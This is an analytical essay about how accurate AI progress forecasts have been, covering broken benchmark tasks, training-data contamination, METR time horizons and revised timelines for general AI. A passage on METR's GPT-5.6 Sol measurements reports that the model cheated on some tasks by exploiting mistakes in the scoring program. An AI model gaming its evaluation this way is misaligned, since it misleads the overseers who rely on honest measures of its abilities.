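Todd also left out the AI Digest survey, whose forecasters were about right on benchmarks. *AI 2027* is another exception, since its authors estimate that events moved more slowly than in the scenario. Todd treats it as one of the most accurate forecasts because its errors were small compared with the panel's.

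He thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader should have expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18. Their record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which lists four of five settled predictions as failures, including the claims by Amodei and Musk about 2025 and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Both accounts can be right, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a failure and deliberately collects the most prominent claims, which tend to be bold.

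### Better forecasters or easier questions?

The forecasts for 2025 look better than those in Steinhardt's contest, mainly because none missed by as much as the contest's forecast for the MATH benchmark. On the four benchmarks that AI Digest scored in percentages, forecasters missed by an average of ten percentage points, compared with 13.5 in Steinhardt's contest. Without MATH, the contest's average would have been only 5.5.

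The difference is better explained by when each group saw the decisive new method than by how far ahead they were predicting, which was about a year for both. Step-by-step reasoning sharply raised MATH scores after Steinhardt's forecasters had answered. Reasoning models had already appeared in 2024, and most of AI Digest's forecasters could see o3's results before they gave a number. Anyone forecasting FrontierMath a few weeks earlier would have started from a score of 2%.

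Some people also seem to have learned from the earlier misses, as Steinhardt did in his second year, but others didn't. AI Digest's forecasters predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. The expert panel answered more than half a year later, yet most of its members expected less than 32% for the end of 2026. The panel was further off despite having more information, so AI Digest's good result probably depended a lot on who took part.

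Those people may have been right only because they expected rapid progress and progress in 2025 was rapid. In a year when AI stalled, the same habits would have produced forecasts that were much too high, and the cautious panel would have been more accurate.

Errors in the assumed growth rate also matter less in one-year forecasts than in longer ones. If a forecaster thinks the time horizon doubles every seven months when it actually doubles every four, her forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and more than 14 after three. The experts' forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro show the same problem, since a single new model reached the score they had forecast for 2030.

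AI Digest has collected a second set of forecasts, for 2026, covering benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. It stopped taking answers on 25 January, before METR had measured Opus 4.6 and ten months before its report on Anthropic. In 2025, forecasters could do well on most benchmarks by extending the recent trend. If progress did accelerate in 2026, forecasts made that way will have been too low, and the final results will show whether any forecasters predicted the acceleration.

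## When do benchmark scores mislead the people judging a forecast?

AI Digest's forecasters predicted that AI would score 88% on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, but the result was 80.9%. This may not mean they expected too much of AI, because many of the benchmark's hardest tasks turned out to be broken. A sound forecast can look too high if the test rejects correct answers, or too low if the AI has already seen the test.

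### Broken tasks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real changes to 12 open-source Python projects. The AI gets a description of a problem and the code from before programmers fixed it. Its solution has to pass hidden tests that come from the original fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

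- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three.
- Seven tasks had other faults.

Three experts had reviewed every task before OpenAI released the set in 2024, and they still missed faults in about one task in six.

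An invented example shows what this does to a forecast. A benchmark has 500 questions, and 80 of them are broken so that no correct answer can pass. A forecaster expects AI to score 90% by a certain date. By then, AI can solve 95% of the 420 sound questions, which is 399. Its score is 399 out of 500, or 79.8%, so the forecaster seems to have overestimated AI by ten points, although it did better than she expected on the questions that worked. In general,

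score = (1 − b) × a + b × g

where b is the share of broken questions, a is the AI's success rate on the sound ones and g is its success rate on the broken ones. If g is zero, the score can't go above 1 − b, which is 84% in this example.

On SWE-bench Verified, the share of broken tasks, b, is 82/500, so an AI that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. If the record-holder, which scored 80.9%, failed them all, it solved 97% of the sound tasks. That figure is probably too high, because AI passes some broken tasks too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. If those 31 were among the 82 broken tasks, and the record-holder passed as many, it solved about 89% of the sound tasks. In that case, forecasters who predicted 88% on the assumption that every task worked would have been almost exactly right about the sound tasks.

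Faulty tasks may therefore explain more of the miss than Epoch AI thought. But the audit was unlikely to find faults that raise scores, because tests that accept wrong solutions would mostly be among the other 362 tasks, which o3 passed consistently and OpenAI didn't check. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that weak tests and leaked solutions had inflated success rates on SWE-bench several times over. So the true success rate on sound tasks could be well below 89%.

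OpenAI advised other companies to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249.

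The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, but a score of 80.3% means passing about 587. So even an AI that solved every sound task must have passed about 105 broken ones. Some of these had tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution, but the engineers named this as the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so the AI must have passed others by guessing or remembering a requirement that the task didn't state.

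### One forecast, two versions of FrontierMath

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) assumed 10%, a figure meant to be cautious. AI models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that the same models would solve fewer than 70% even with unlimited attempts. Allowing for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond them.

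FrontierMath's real error rate was much higher. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that, after the human review that followed, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%.

If a third of the problems had no attainable right answer, the models of October 2025 had already solved about 85% of the rest at least once, and they may have been able to solve nearly all of them.

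Epoch AI had also projected a score of 70% in the first half of 2026. That was probably impossible on the original problems, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the easier three tiers of the corrected version in June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The projection therefore looks too high or much too low depending on which version is used to judge it.

AI Digest's forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 almost exactly matched the actual score. But if a third of the problems were unsolvable, AI was solving about 61% of the rest, so anyone who meant the forecast as a measure of mathematical ability underestimated that ability.

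Test conditions can also change scores. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch AI let models write and read ten times as much text per problem. In an earlier trial, GPT-5 scored 29% with the larger limit and 25% without it, although a difference of that size could be chance. Scores differed much more between ARC-AGI-3's two set-ups.

### Problems the AI has seen before

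The public text and code in a model's training data can include a benchmark's questions and answers. A model trained on them may score higher than its general ability would otherwise allow. Researchers have several ways to detect this.

One way to check whether a model has seen a benchmark's tasks before is to test whether it can reproduce details of them. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, over as many as 15 exchanges, and used another model to judge how much the answers revealed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one solution, down to the line numbers, when given only the task's identification code. All three models, including OpenAI's own, had memorized at least some of the tasks. This proves that they had seen those tasks, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores.

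An AI's written reasoning can show how it used what it remembered. The tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had introduced this setting in about version 4.1. Its prior exposure to the project let it pass a broken test that a good programmer might fail.

Researchers can also compare models' performance on familiar and unfamiliar material. Margondai and colleagues report that, given only a description of a bug, models identify the file containing it far more often in SWE-bench's projects than in other projects.

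The most direct check is to keep some solutions secret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the first three tiers, while Epoch AI keeps the other 53 solutions to itself. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 and 42% of the 53. Because the second set is so small, the margin of error on this 10-point gap is about 15 points, so the gap could be chance or a real advantage from having the solutions.

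On Tier 4, the hardest set, the same model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of those it didn't. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar gap for GPT-5.2 Pro, 18% and 50%. Having the answers can't make a model do worse, so the Tier 4 problems OpenAI couldn't access may be easier. These results don't suggest that OpenAI's access raised its scores, but the comparison is too rough to rule out a small effect.

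### When AI outgrows the test

METR's time horizons have become unreliable because the best AI systems now succeed at most of METR's tasks. If an AI usually succeeds even at the longest tasks, METR can only estimate the AI's 50% horizon by extending the fitted curve beyond the length of those tasks, so METR distrusts values above 16 hours.

METR says its current set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original. Suppose all 31 took exactly eight hours. By METR's formula, with a β of 0.6, an AI with a 71-hour horizon would complete about 27 of them, and an AI with a 270-hour horizon would complete about 30. A difference of about three tasks would therefore separate a horizon of almost two working weeks from one of almost seven.

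METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar range, with horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated. An AI can cheat by, for example, exploiting a mistake in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR didn't consider these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 would be too high judged by the first figure and too low judged by the other two.

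METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in its curve fitting lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. That is a little over a month of progress at the same pace, so cheating was a much larger problem than this mistake for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR (2026) called the task set "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February and said that measuring stronger AI would require longer tasks. In August, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed the January version as current.

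### Costa's audit of the public record

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but found that the data couldn't support the forecast he wanted. He instead published an audit of the data, covering 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 events up to 12 August 2026, including releases, test results and corrections.

To predict time horizons from the computing power used in training, a forecaster needs both figures for the same systems, but only seven of the 62 systems in the audit had both. METR had measured 26 of the 27 closed systems, which people can use only through the company that made them. But 19 of the 27 had no public estimate of the computing power used to train them, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, which people can download, had such an estimate, but METR hadn't measured any of them.

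A change of benchmark version can also be mistaken for a change in AI. On seven systems that METR measured with both its old and new tasks, each doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new ones. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old tasks would then double in less than six on the new ones. Someone who made a forecast with the old version and judged it with the new one would see faster progress even if the AI systems were identical. The estimate is imprecise because it uses only seven systems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.0 to 2.6.

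Costa's third concern is that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73.2%) came from METR, so a flaw in METR's methods could affect most of the record. But he had METR's horizons at both 50% and 80% success for 26 systems, which would account for all 52 results. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%.

The audit is a preprint by a single author, who chose the systems himself and says the list is incomplete. Its percentages therefore describe his selection and may not hold for AI research as a whole. The finding that figures for computing power are missing is more solid, because the gaps result from the companies' secrecy rather than how he counted.

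### Did forecasters still underestimate progress?

The faults push scores in different directions:

| Fault | Effect on the score | How a forecast then looks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct solutions, or the official answer is wrong | Lower | Too high |
| The AI gets too little room to work | Lower | Too high |
| Tests accept incomplete solutions | Higher | Too low |
| The AI saw the problems in training | Higher | Too low |
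| Cheating counts as success | Higher | Too low |

If forecasters' worst misses came from benchmarks with inflated scores, we would have reason to doubt that they underestimate AI. The clearest miss that didn't come from an inflated score is AI's gold at the 2025 Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely. The problems were new, so the AI couldn't have seen them in training.

The evidence from MMLU is more mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5% of its questions have wrong official answers, which lowers the scores of good models. Even so, the 2022 forecast was 10.4 points too low. But the questions are public, so models may have seen some of them in training, which would raise their scores. The same is true of MATH, despite the contest's limits on training data.

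Correcting a benchmark can also make a forecast look further off than it was. Todd's FrontierMath forecast of 32% was 62 points below the best score in September 2026, but Epoch AI had corrected the problems in the meantime. If a third of the original problems were unsolvable, the highest possible score on them was about 67%, so the correction could account for almost half of the gap. His forecast would still have been far too low if AI had scored close to 67% on the original problems.

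The evidence for the best-known overestimates is weaker. AI Digest's overestimate and the clearest miss in *AI 2027*, which forecast a score of 85% by mid-2025, both concern SWE-bench Verified. An AI that failed every broken task couldn't have scored 85%. But the best score at the time was only 74.5%, so broken tasks explain only part of that error. Overall, the known faults in benchmarks weaken the evidence that forecasters expected too much more than the evidence that they expected too little.

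### Do better scores mean better work?

An accurate score can still mislead someone who treats it as a measure of useful work. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 means performing as well as the human experts who set the standard, and AI reached 1.13 in 2025. Epoch AI argues that this doesn't mean AI can automate research, because the tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real projects can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once.

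Giving people more time can also reverse the result. Margondai and colleagues report that in an earlier comparison on RE-Bench, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the AI.

More realistic tests have shown lower scores but also rapid gains. In TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company where AI agents have to browse the web, write code and talk to colleagues, the best agents completed about 30% of 175 tasks. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, of the kind a professional might do for a client or manager. Professionals judged the best 2025 model's work to be at least as good as a human expert's on just under half of the tasks, about three times the rate for the previous year's models. This is good evidence that benchmark gains carry over to well-defined work. But OpenAI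 designed the test, the graders often disagreed, and the models didn't have to work out what the client wanted.

Faulty benchmark questions don't affect revenue. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that AI is becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines expect. Epoch AI thinks AI companies' revenue may be a counterexample, since it grew about 4.8 times in 2025 and was almost double AI Digest's median forecast. Customers clearly found something worth paying for, but sales figures don't separate spending on work that AI has taken over from spending on tools that companies are still trying out.

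## Do past errors justify changing a forecast of general AI?

A forecaster who gives general AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 could respond to past errors by moving her date later, moving it earlier, or keeping it but becoming less sure. People have argued for each response. All three arguments are based on errors in other forecasts, so their conclusions about current forecasts of general AI can be wrong even if those errors are real.

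### Past optimism failed, so expect general AI later

The argument for longer timelines goes like this:

1. Researchers who gave dates for general AI in the past expected it too soon.
2. People who give dates now are making the same mistake.
3. General AI will therefore arrive later than they say.

Simon, Minsky and Good were too optimistic, but the record of errors would lean toward optimism however skilled the forecasters were. As long as general AI hasn't arrived, every forecast whose date has passed was too early, and none can be shown to be too late. If general AI arrives in 2030, the median date of 2061 from AI Impacts' 2016 survey will have been 31 years too late, but that error can't be counted yet.

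The second premise assumes that forecasters keep erring in the same direction. The AI Futures Project's recent revisions give reason to doubt this. In December 2025 it released a model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. A significant reason, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), was that the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. Eleven months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that this speed-up was already larger than any of them had thought likely. If METR is right, the December revision made their forecast worse.

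Second Thoughts gives a better argument for long timelines because it explains the optimism. It argues that, as with driverless cars, people discover the full difficulty of general AI only as they solve parts of it. In 2023 the blog expected general AI to take decades. It pointed out that the tasks AI was then mastering, such as exams and document summaries, were ones a new employee could do in the first five minutes of a job, without knowing anything about the company and without a long process of drafting and revising. Success at these tasks gives little reason to expect that AI will soon master work that requires such knowledge or revision.

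This argument has held up only in part. By 2026 AI could do software tasks that take a person hours, which usually involve a lot of revising. It still struggles with work that depends on months of accumulated experience. Even Demis Hassabis, who expects general AI within a few years, said in April 2026 that AI still lacked continuous learning and had trouble with memory, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). These weaknesses are a reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend current abilities, but they aren't enough to work out how many years to add.

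Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, also thinks people have underestimated the difficulty of the real world. He said in January 2026 that many people had moved their dates later over the past year as they noticed how uneven AI's performance was, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. He added that the world's "enormous inertia" would delay a complete transformation of society. Inertia is a good reason to expect AI to spread slowly, but a weaker reason to expect laboratories to build general AI late.

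### Benchmark scores came early, so expect general AI sooner

The opposite argument has the same form:

1. Since 2021, most forecasters have expected lower benchmark scores than AI went on to achieve.
2. Their forecasts of general AI contain the same error.
3. General AI will therefore arrive sooner than they say.

Todd nearly holds this view. In March 2025 he wrote that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he underestimated the rate of progress. He also recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict AI's recent advances in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that prediction "pure fantasy".

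Benchmark scores have arrived earlier than forecast often enough to support the first premise, despite exceptions such as SWE-bench Verified. But many forecasters have already moved their dates earlier in response. The median date for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' surveys moved from 2059 to 2042 between 2022 and 2024. Subtracting several years from 2042 because forecasters underestimated the scores of 2022 counts the same surprise twice. Only results from after December 2024, when the researchers answered the survey, could justify a further change.

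Whether to change a forecast also depends on whose predictions were wrong. Superforecasters and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected too little progress, while *AI 2027*, which gave much shorter timelines, predicted too much for 2025. Moving everyone's date earlier would correct the panel's error but make *AI 2027*'s worse. A forecaster should shorten her timeline if she underestimated benchmark scores and had based her date on them. If she expects general AI late because robots are clumsy, an unexpectedly good mathematics score gives her little reason to change her mind.

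The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has shortened his timeline, but not because of past forecasting errors. "Past predictive failures are not what is important," he writes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks people should look directly at how fast AI is improving, and that many who changed their forecasts after METR's November report had ignored months of similar evidence from AI companies.

### Errors ran both ways, so widen the range

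A more cautious argument leaves the median date alone:

1. Forecasters have expected some milestones too soon and others too late.
2. Such errors show that forecasts are less certain than they look, but not which way they lean.
3. Forecasters should therefore keep their median dates and widen the range around them.

Armstrong and Sotala reached much the same conclusion in 2012. Sarma and colleagues make a related recommendation, that governments prepare for several possible timelines instead of debating exact probabilities. They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is.

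This argument has the best support of the three, but its second premise doesn't account for a pattern in the errors. Milestones in writing, coding and mathematics mostly came earlier than predicted, while household robots and driverless cars came later. A forecaster whose definition of general AI includes physical work has more reason to allow for late dates than one whose definition covers only office work.

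Keeping the median also doesn't leave the rest of the forecast unchanged. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and an 80% chance of taking between 5 and 20 years. She decides she was overconfident and stretches the range to between 2.5 and 40 years. If her uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, the forecasts compare as follows:

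| | Original forecast | Wider forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | End of 2031 | Mid-2029 |
| 50% chance by | End of 2036 | End of 2036 |
| 90% chance by | End of 2046 | End of 2066 |
| Chance within three years | 1.3% | 13% |
| Average wait | 11.6 years | 18 years |

Becoming less certain has raised the forecast probability of general AI within three years about tenfold and added more than six years to the average forecast wait. This change may matter more to someone deciding how urgently to prepare than moving the median by a year or two would.

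New evidence also tends to move a forecast's median and the width of its range in the same direction. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said its forecasters would probably become slightly more confident if timelines shortened or stayed the same, but might become less confident if timelines lengthened. A later date spreads the uncertainty over more years, and computing power and the number of researchers also grow more slowly further into the future.

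### Why tasks say little about general AI

All three arguments treat errors about tasks, or about past general-AI dates, as if they carried over to general AI now. For tasks, this is often wrong because general AI needs all the important abilities at once, so its date depends on the slowest of them. Suppose general AI needed only five abilities:

| Invented ability | Forecast | What happens |
|---|---|---|
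| Pass university exams | 2027 | 2023 |
| Write software | 2030 | 2026 |
| Prove new theorems | 2035 | 2026 |
| Run a long project without help | 2036 | 2036 |
| Learn a new job from experience | 2045 | 2045 |

Three of the five milestones arrive between four and nine years early, yet general AI still arrives in 2045, as forecast. Averaging the errors would have suggested moving that forecast more than three years earlier. If the first four had arrived on time and only learning from experience had come five years early, general AI would have arrived in 2040.

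The main objection is that some abilities speed up the development of others. If AI can do AI research, it might discover how AI can learn a new job long before human researchers would have. The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on this, so it focuses much more on coding and research than on exams or games. On its view, every remaining forecast date could change if AI learned to do research earlier or later than expected, but a similar surprise about laundry would hardly matter.

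To get a date from a trend, forecasters must also decide how good AI has to be. The post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the current growth in time horizons suggests general AI in about three years, though it expects growth to slow. But AI Futures Project wrote in August 2026 that it is unclear what time horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, with revenue as another method.

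### Two readings of an early benchmark score

When AI passes a benchmark years earlier than forecast, progress toward general AI may be faster than people thought, or the benchmark may have measured less of general intelligence than they thought, as happened with chess.

Suppose a forecaster considers them equally likely before she sees the score. She thinks the early result had a probability of 0.6 if progress is faster and 0.5 if the test is weaker. By Bayes' rule, the probability of faster progress is then

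(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.55

so it rises only from 50% to about 55%. The result might have been astonishing, but it was almost equally astonishing under both readings, so it barely separates them.

The effect on her forecast of general AI is smaller still. Suppose she gives general AI a 60% chance by 2040 if progress is faster and 30% if the test was weaker. The result then raises her overall probability from 45% to just over 46%.

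Five independent surprises of the same strength would raise the probability of faster progress to 71%. But recent surprises often have a common cause, such as one improvement in language models, and the benchmarks may share a weakness. If they all test short questions with clear answers, she would learn little from a fifth high score that she hadn't learned from the first four.

The figures 0.6 and 0.5 are invented, and a forecaster who thinks a benchmark is hard to pass without general ability should use numbers further apart. Both readings can also be true. If progress is faster than she thought but the benchmark measures less than she thought, the effects on her timeline partly cancel.

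### What evidence would separate them?

Evidence can help distinguish faster progress from exaggerated benchmark results if it is much more likely under one explanation than the other. Open-ended research is a good test because it has no answer key and the AI has to decide which ideas to pursue. Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of producing research that specialists accept if progress is faster, and a 10% chance if benchmarks have exaggerated its abilities. If the initial probability of faster progress is 55%, a success would raise it to 83% and a failure would lower it to 45%.

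*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers and asked the papers' original authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. Before the test, the researchers had asked twelve of their coauthors how likely the agents were to satisfy the reviewers. Seven gave 30% or less, four gave 40% to 60%, and one gave 95%. Seven of the twelve expected any failure to be mainly one of creativity and judgement.

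This result favours the weaker-test reading, but two papers are a very small sample, and the experiment used agents available in mid-2026. The experiment is worth repeating with newer models and enough papers to measure a success rate. Because the coauthors wrote down their expectations first, it would be hard to dismiss a later success as something everyone had expected.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the faster-progress reading, because it examines how quickly a company is improving its AI and why. But its central estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up comes from an index of benchmark scores, so the estimate has the same fault if those benchmarks measure too little. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to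 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

METR's evidence about the work is harder to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Infobae reports that METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, partly because employees gave them little thought and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the report had several plausible interpretations. The report is still stronger evidence than another high score, but it doesn't settle which reading is right.

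Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider long timelines if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision. That is about half the threshold, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and leading a task under supervision is less than automating it.

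### Do accurate forecasters have better timelines?

In AI Digest's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made no more accurate short-run forecasts than the others. Epoch AI reports that those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. If people with short timelines had consistently forecast better, that would have been a reason to trust their dates for general AI.

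An example from Epoch AI helps explain this result. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued publicly that general AI is decades away. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has much shorter timelines. One crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmarks measure progress toward general AI. Asking both to predict next year's benchmark scores can't settle that disagreement, because they might give the same number.

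The Persuasion Tournament offers a less direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* divides participants into four groups by their accuracy on the questions that had already resolved, and compares their estimates of long-term risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

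However, this tests beliefs about catastrophe, not timelines. Someone can expect general AI in 2030 and still think it will be safe. The accuracy scores also combined questions about AI with questions about climate technology and weapons, and being right about the price of hydrogen is only weak evidence of good judgement about AI.

A tournament question closer to the subject is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. If he does, a reader who had trusted the two groups equally should favour the experts by nine to one. Most probably he won't, and she should then favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one, which is almost no preference, because both groups thought it unlikely that he would.

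### Current dates for general AI

The latest forecasts use very different definitions:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at mainly non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
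| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One "weakly general" system passes four kinds of test | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general system passes harder tests, including a robotics test | October 2032 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

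AI Impacts has the longest series of surveys. According to Portfolio, the expected wait for general AI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 one, although only eight years had passed. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were conducted before and after ChatGPT's release. The survey tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so a machine that could do every job would count even if nobody used it.

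The Forecasting Research Institute's dates for general AI assume that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists, a condition people often leave out. Its experts put the chance of that agreement at 80%. On that assumption, the median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without it, the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Drawing a straight line between the experts' dates puts the unconditional median at about 2057.

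The panel's date is later than AI Impacts', which is odd because the panel's target excludes physical work. The panel also lets AI cost up to five times as much as human labour, while AI Impacts requires it to be cheaper. But the panel requires a product on the market, and its members must agree that it qualifies. The gap may also reflect who took part and how the questions were worded, so it doesn't measure how long robots will take.

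In an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, 22.3% said that general AI already exists, defined as performing at least as well as a well-trained person over a wide range of intellectual tasks. But 52.4% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Such a small sample is a poor guide to the field, but it suggests that some disagreements about dates are really about what counts as general AI.

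### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. When work on *AI 2027* began, the scenario's schedule was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the start of very rapid AI-driven progress moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The scenario stayed in 2027, which was still his most likely year.

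News reports in January 2026 said that the team had delayed its predictions. According to Antena 3, the team had moved its forecast for full automation of coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. This apparent delay came partly from comparing a most likely year with a median, but it was also partly real, since Kokotajlo wrote that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that his own timeline had become a little longer.

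The dates then moved forward again:

| Revision | Target | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | A company would rather lay off its programmers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Several targets | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027 |

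The first change comes from AI Futures Project and the last from thezvi. None of these targets is quite the same as general AI. The November target, a "superhuman AI researcher", could exist while AI still couldn't run a hospital or repair a roof.

Lifland and colleagues checked their new date in several ways. Extrapolating recent improvement in research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating the speed-ups that employees reported gave mid-2028. When the project kept only the runs of its model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. The results look consistent, but several start from the same report or from Anthropic's own data, so they are much weaker evidence than independent forecasts would be.

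Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction but too far. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Metaculus and Hassabis

Metaculus' date for a weakly general AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, even though benchmark scores kept rising. To qualify, a single system has to do well on a language test and the mathematics part of the SAT, explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. A laboratory might be able to build such a system but never run the required tests, much as AI companies have neglected Angry Birds. Another reason to move a near date later is that time passed without the event happening.

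Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power had all moved toward earlier dates, and that this agreement strengthened the signal. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people behind all three had seen the same language models and could read one another's forecasts. Metaculus' later date for weakly general AI also shows that the trend isn't universal.

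Hassabis predicted general AI in five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and in two or three years in October, according to Tom's Guide. But The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that other outlets give different earlier figures. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to get governments and the public to pay attention, so his public dates may not be purely forecasts.

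### What would change forecasters' minds?

Kokotajlo and Lifland publicly lengthened their timelines when they came to expect less help from AI in research, and shortened them when METR reported more help. They call METR's report the single biggest influence on their November forecast, so a lower estimate from METR should lead them to lengthen their timelines again.

According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra read the same report and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Failure on some of her ten tasks for 2026 could be evidence against short timelines. If AI can prove new theorems but still can't plan a wedding, its abilities may be less general than its research results imply.

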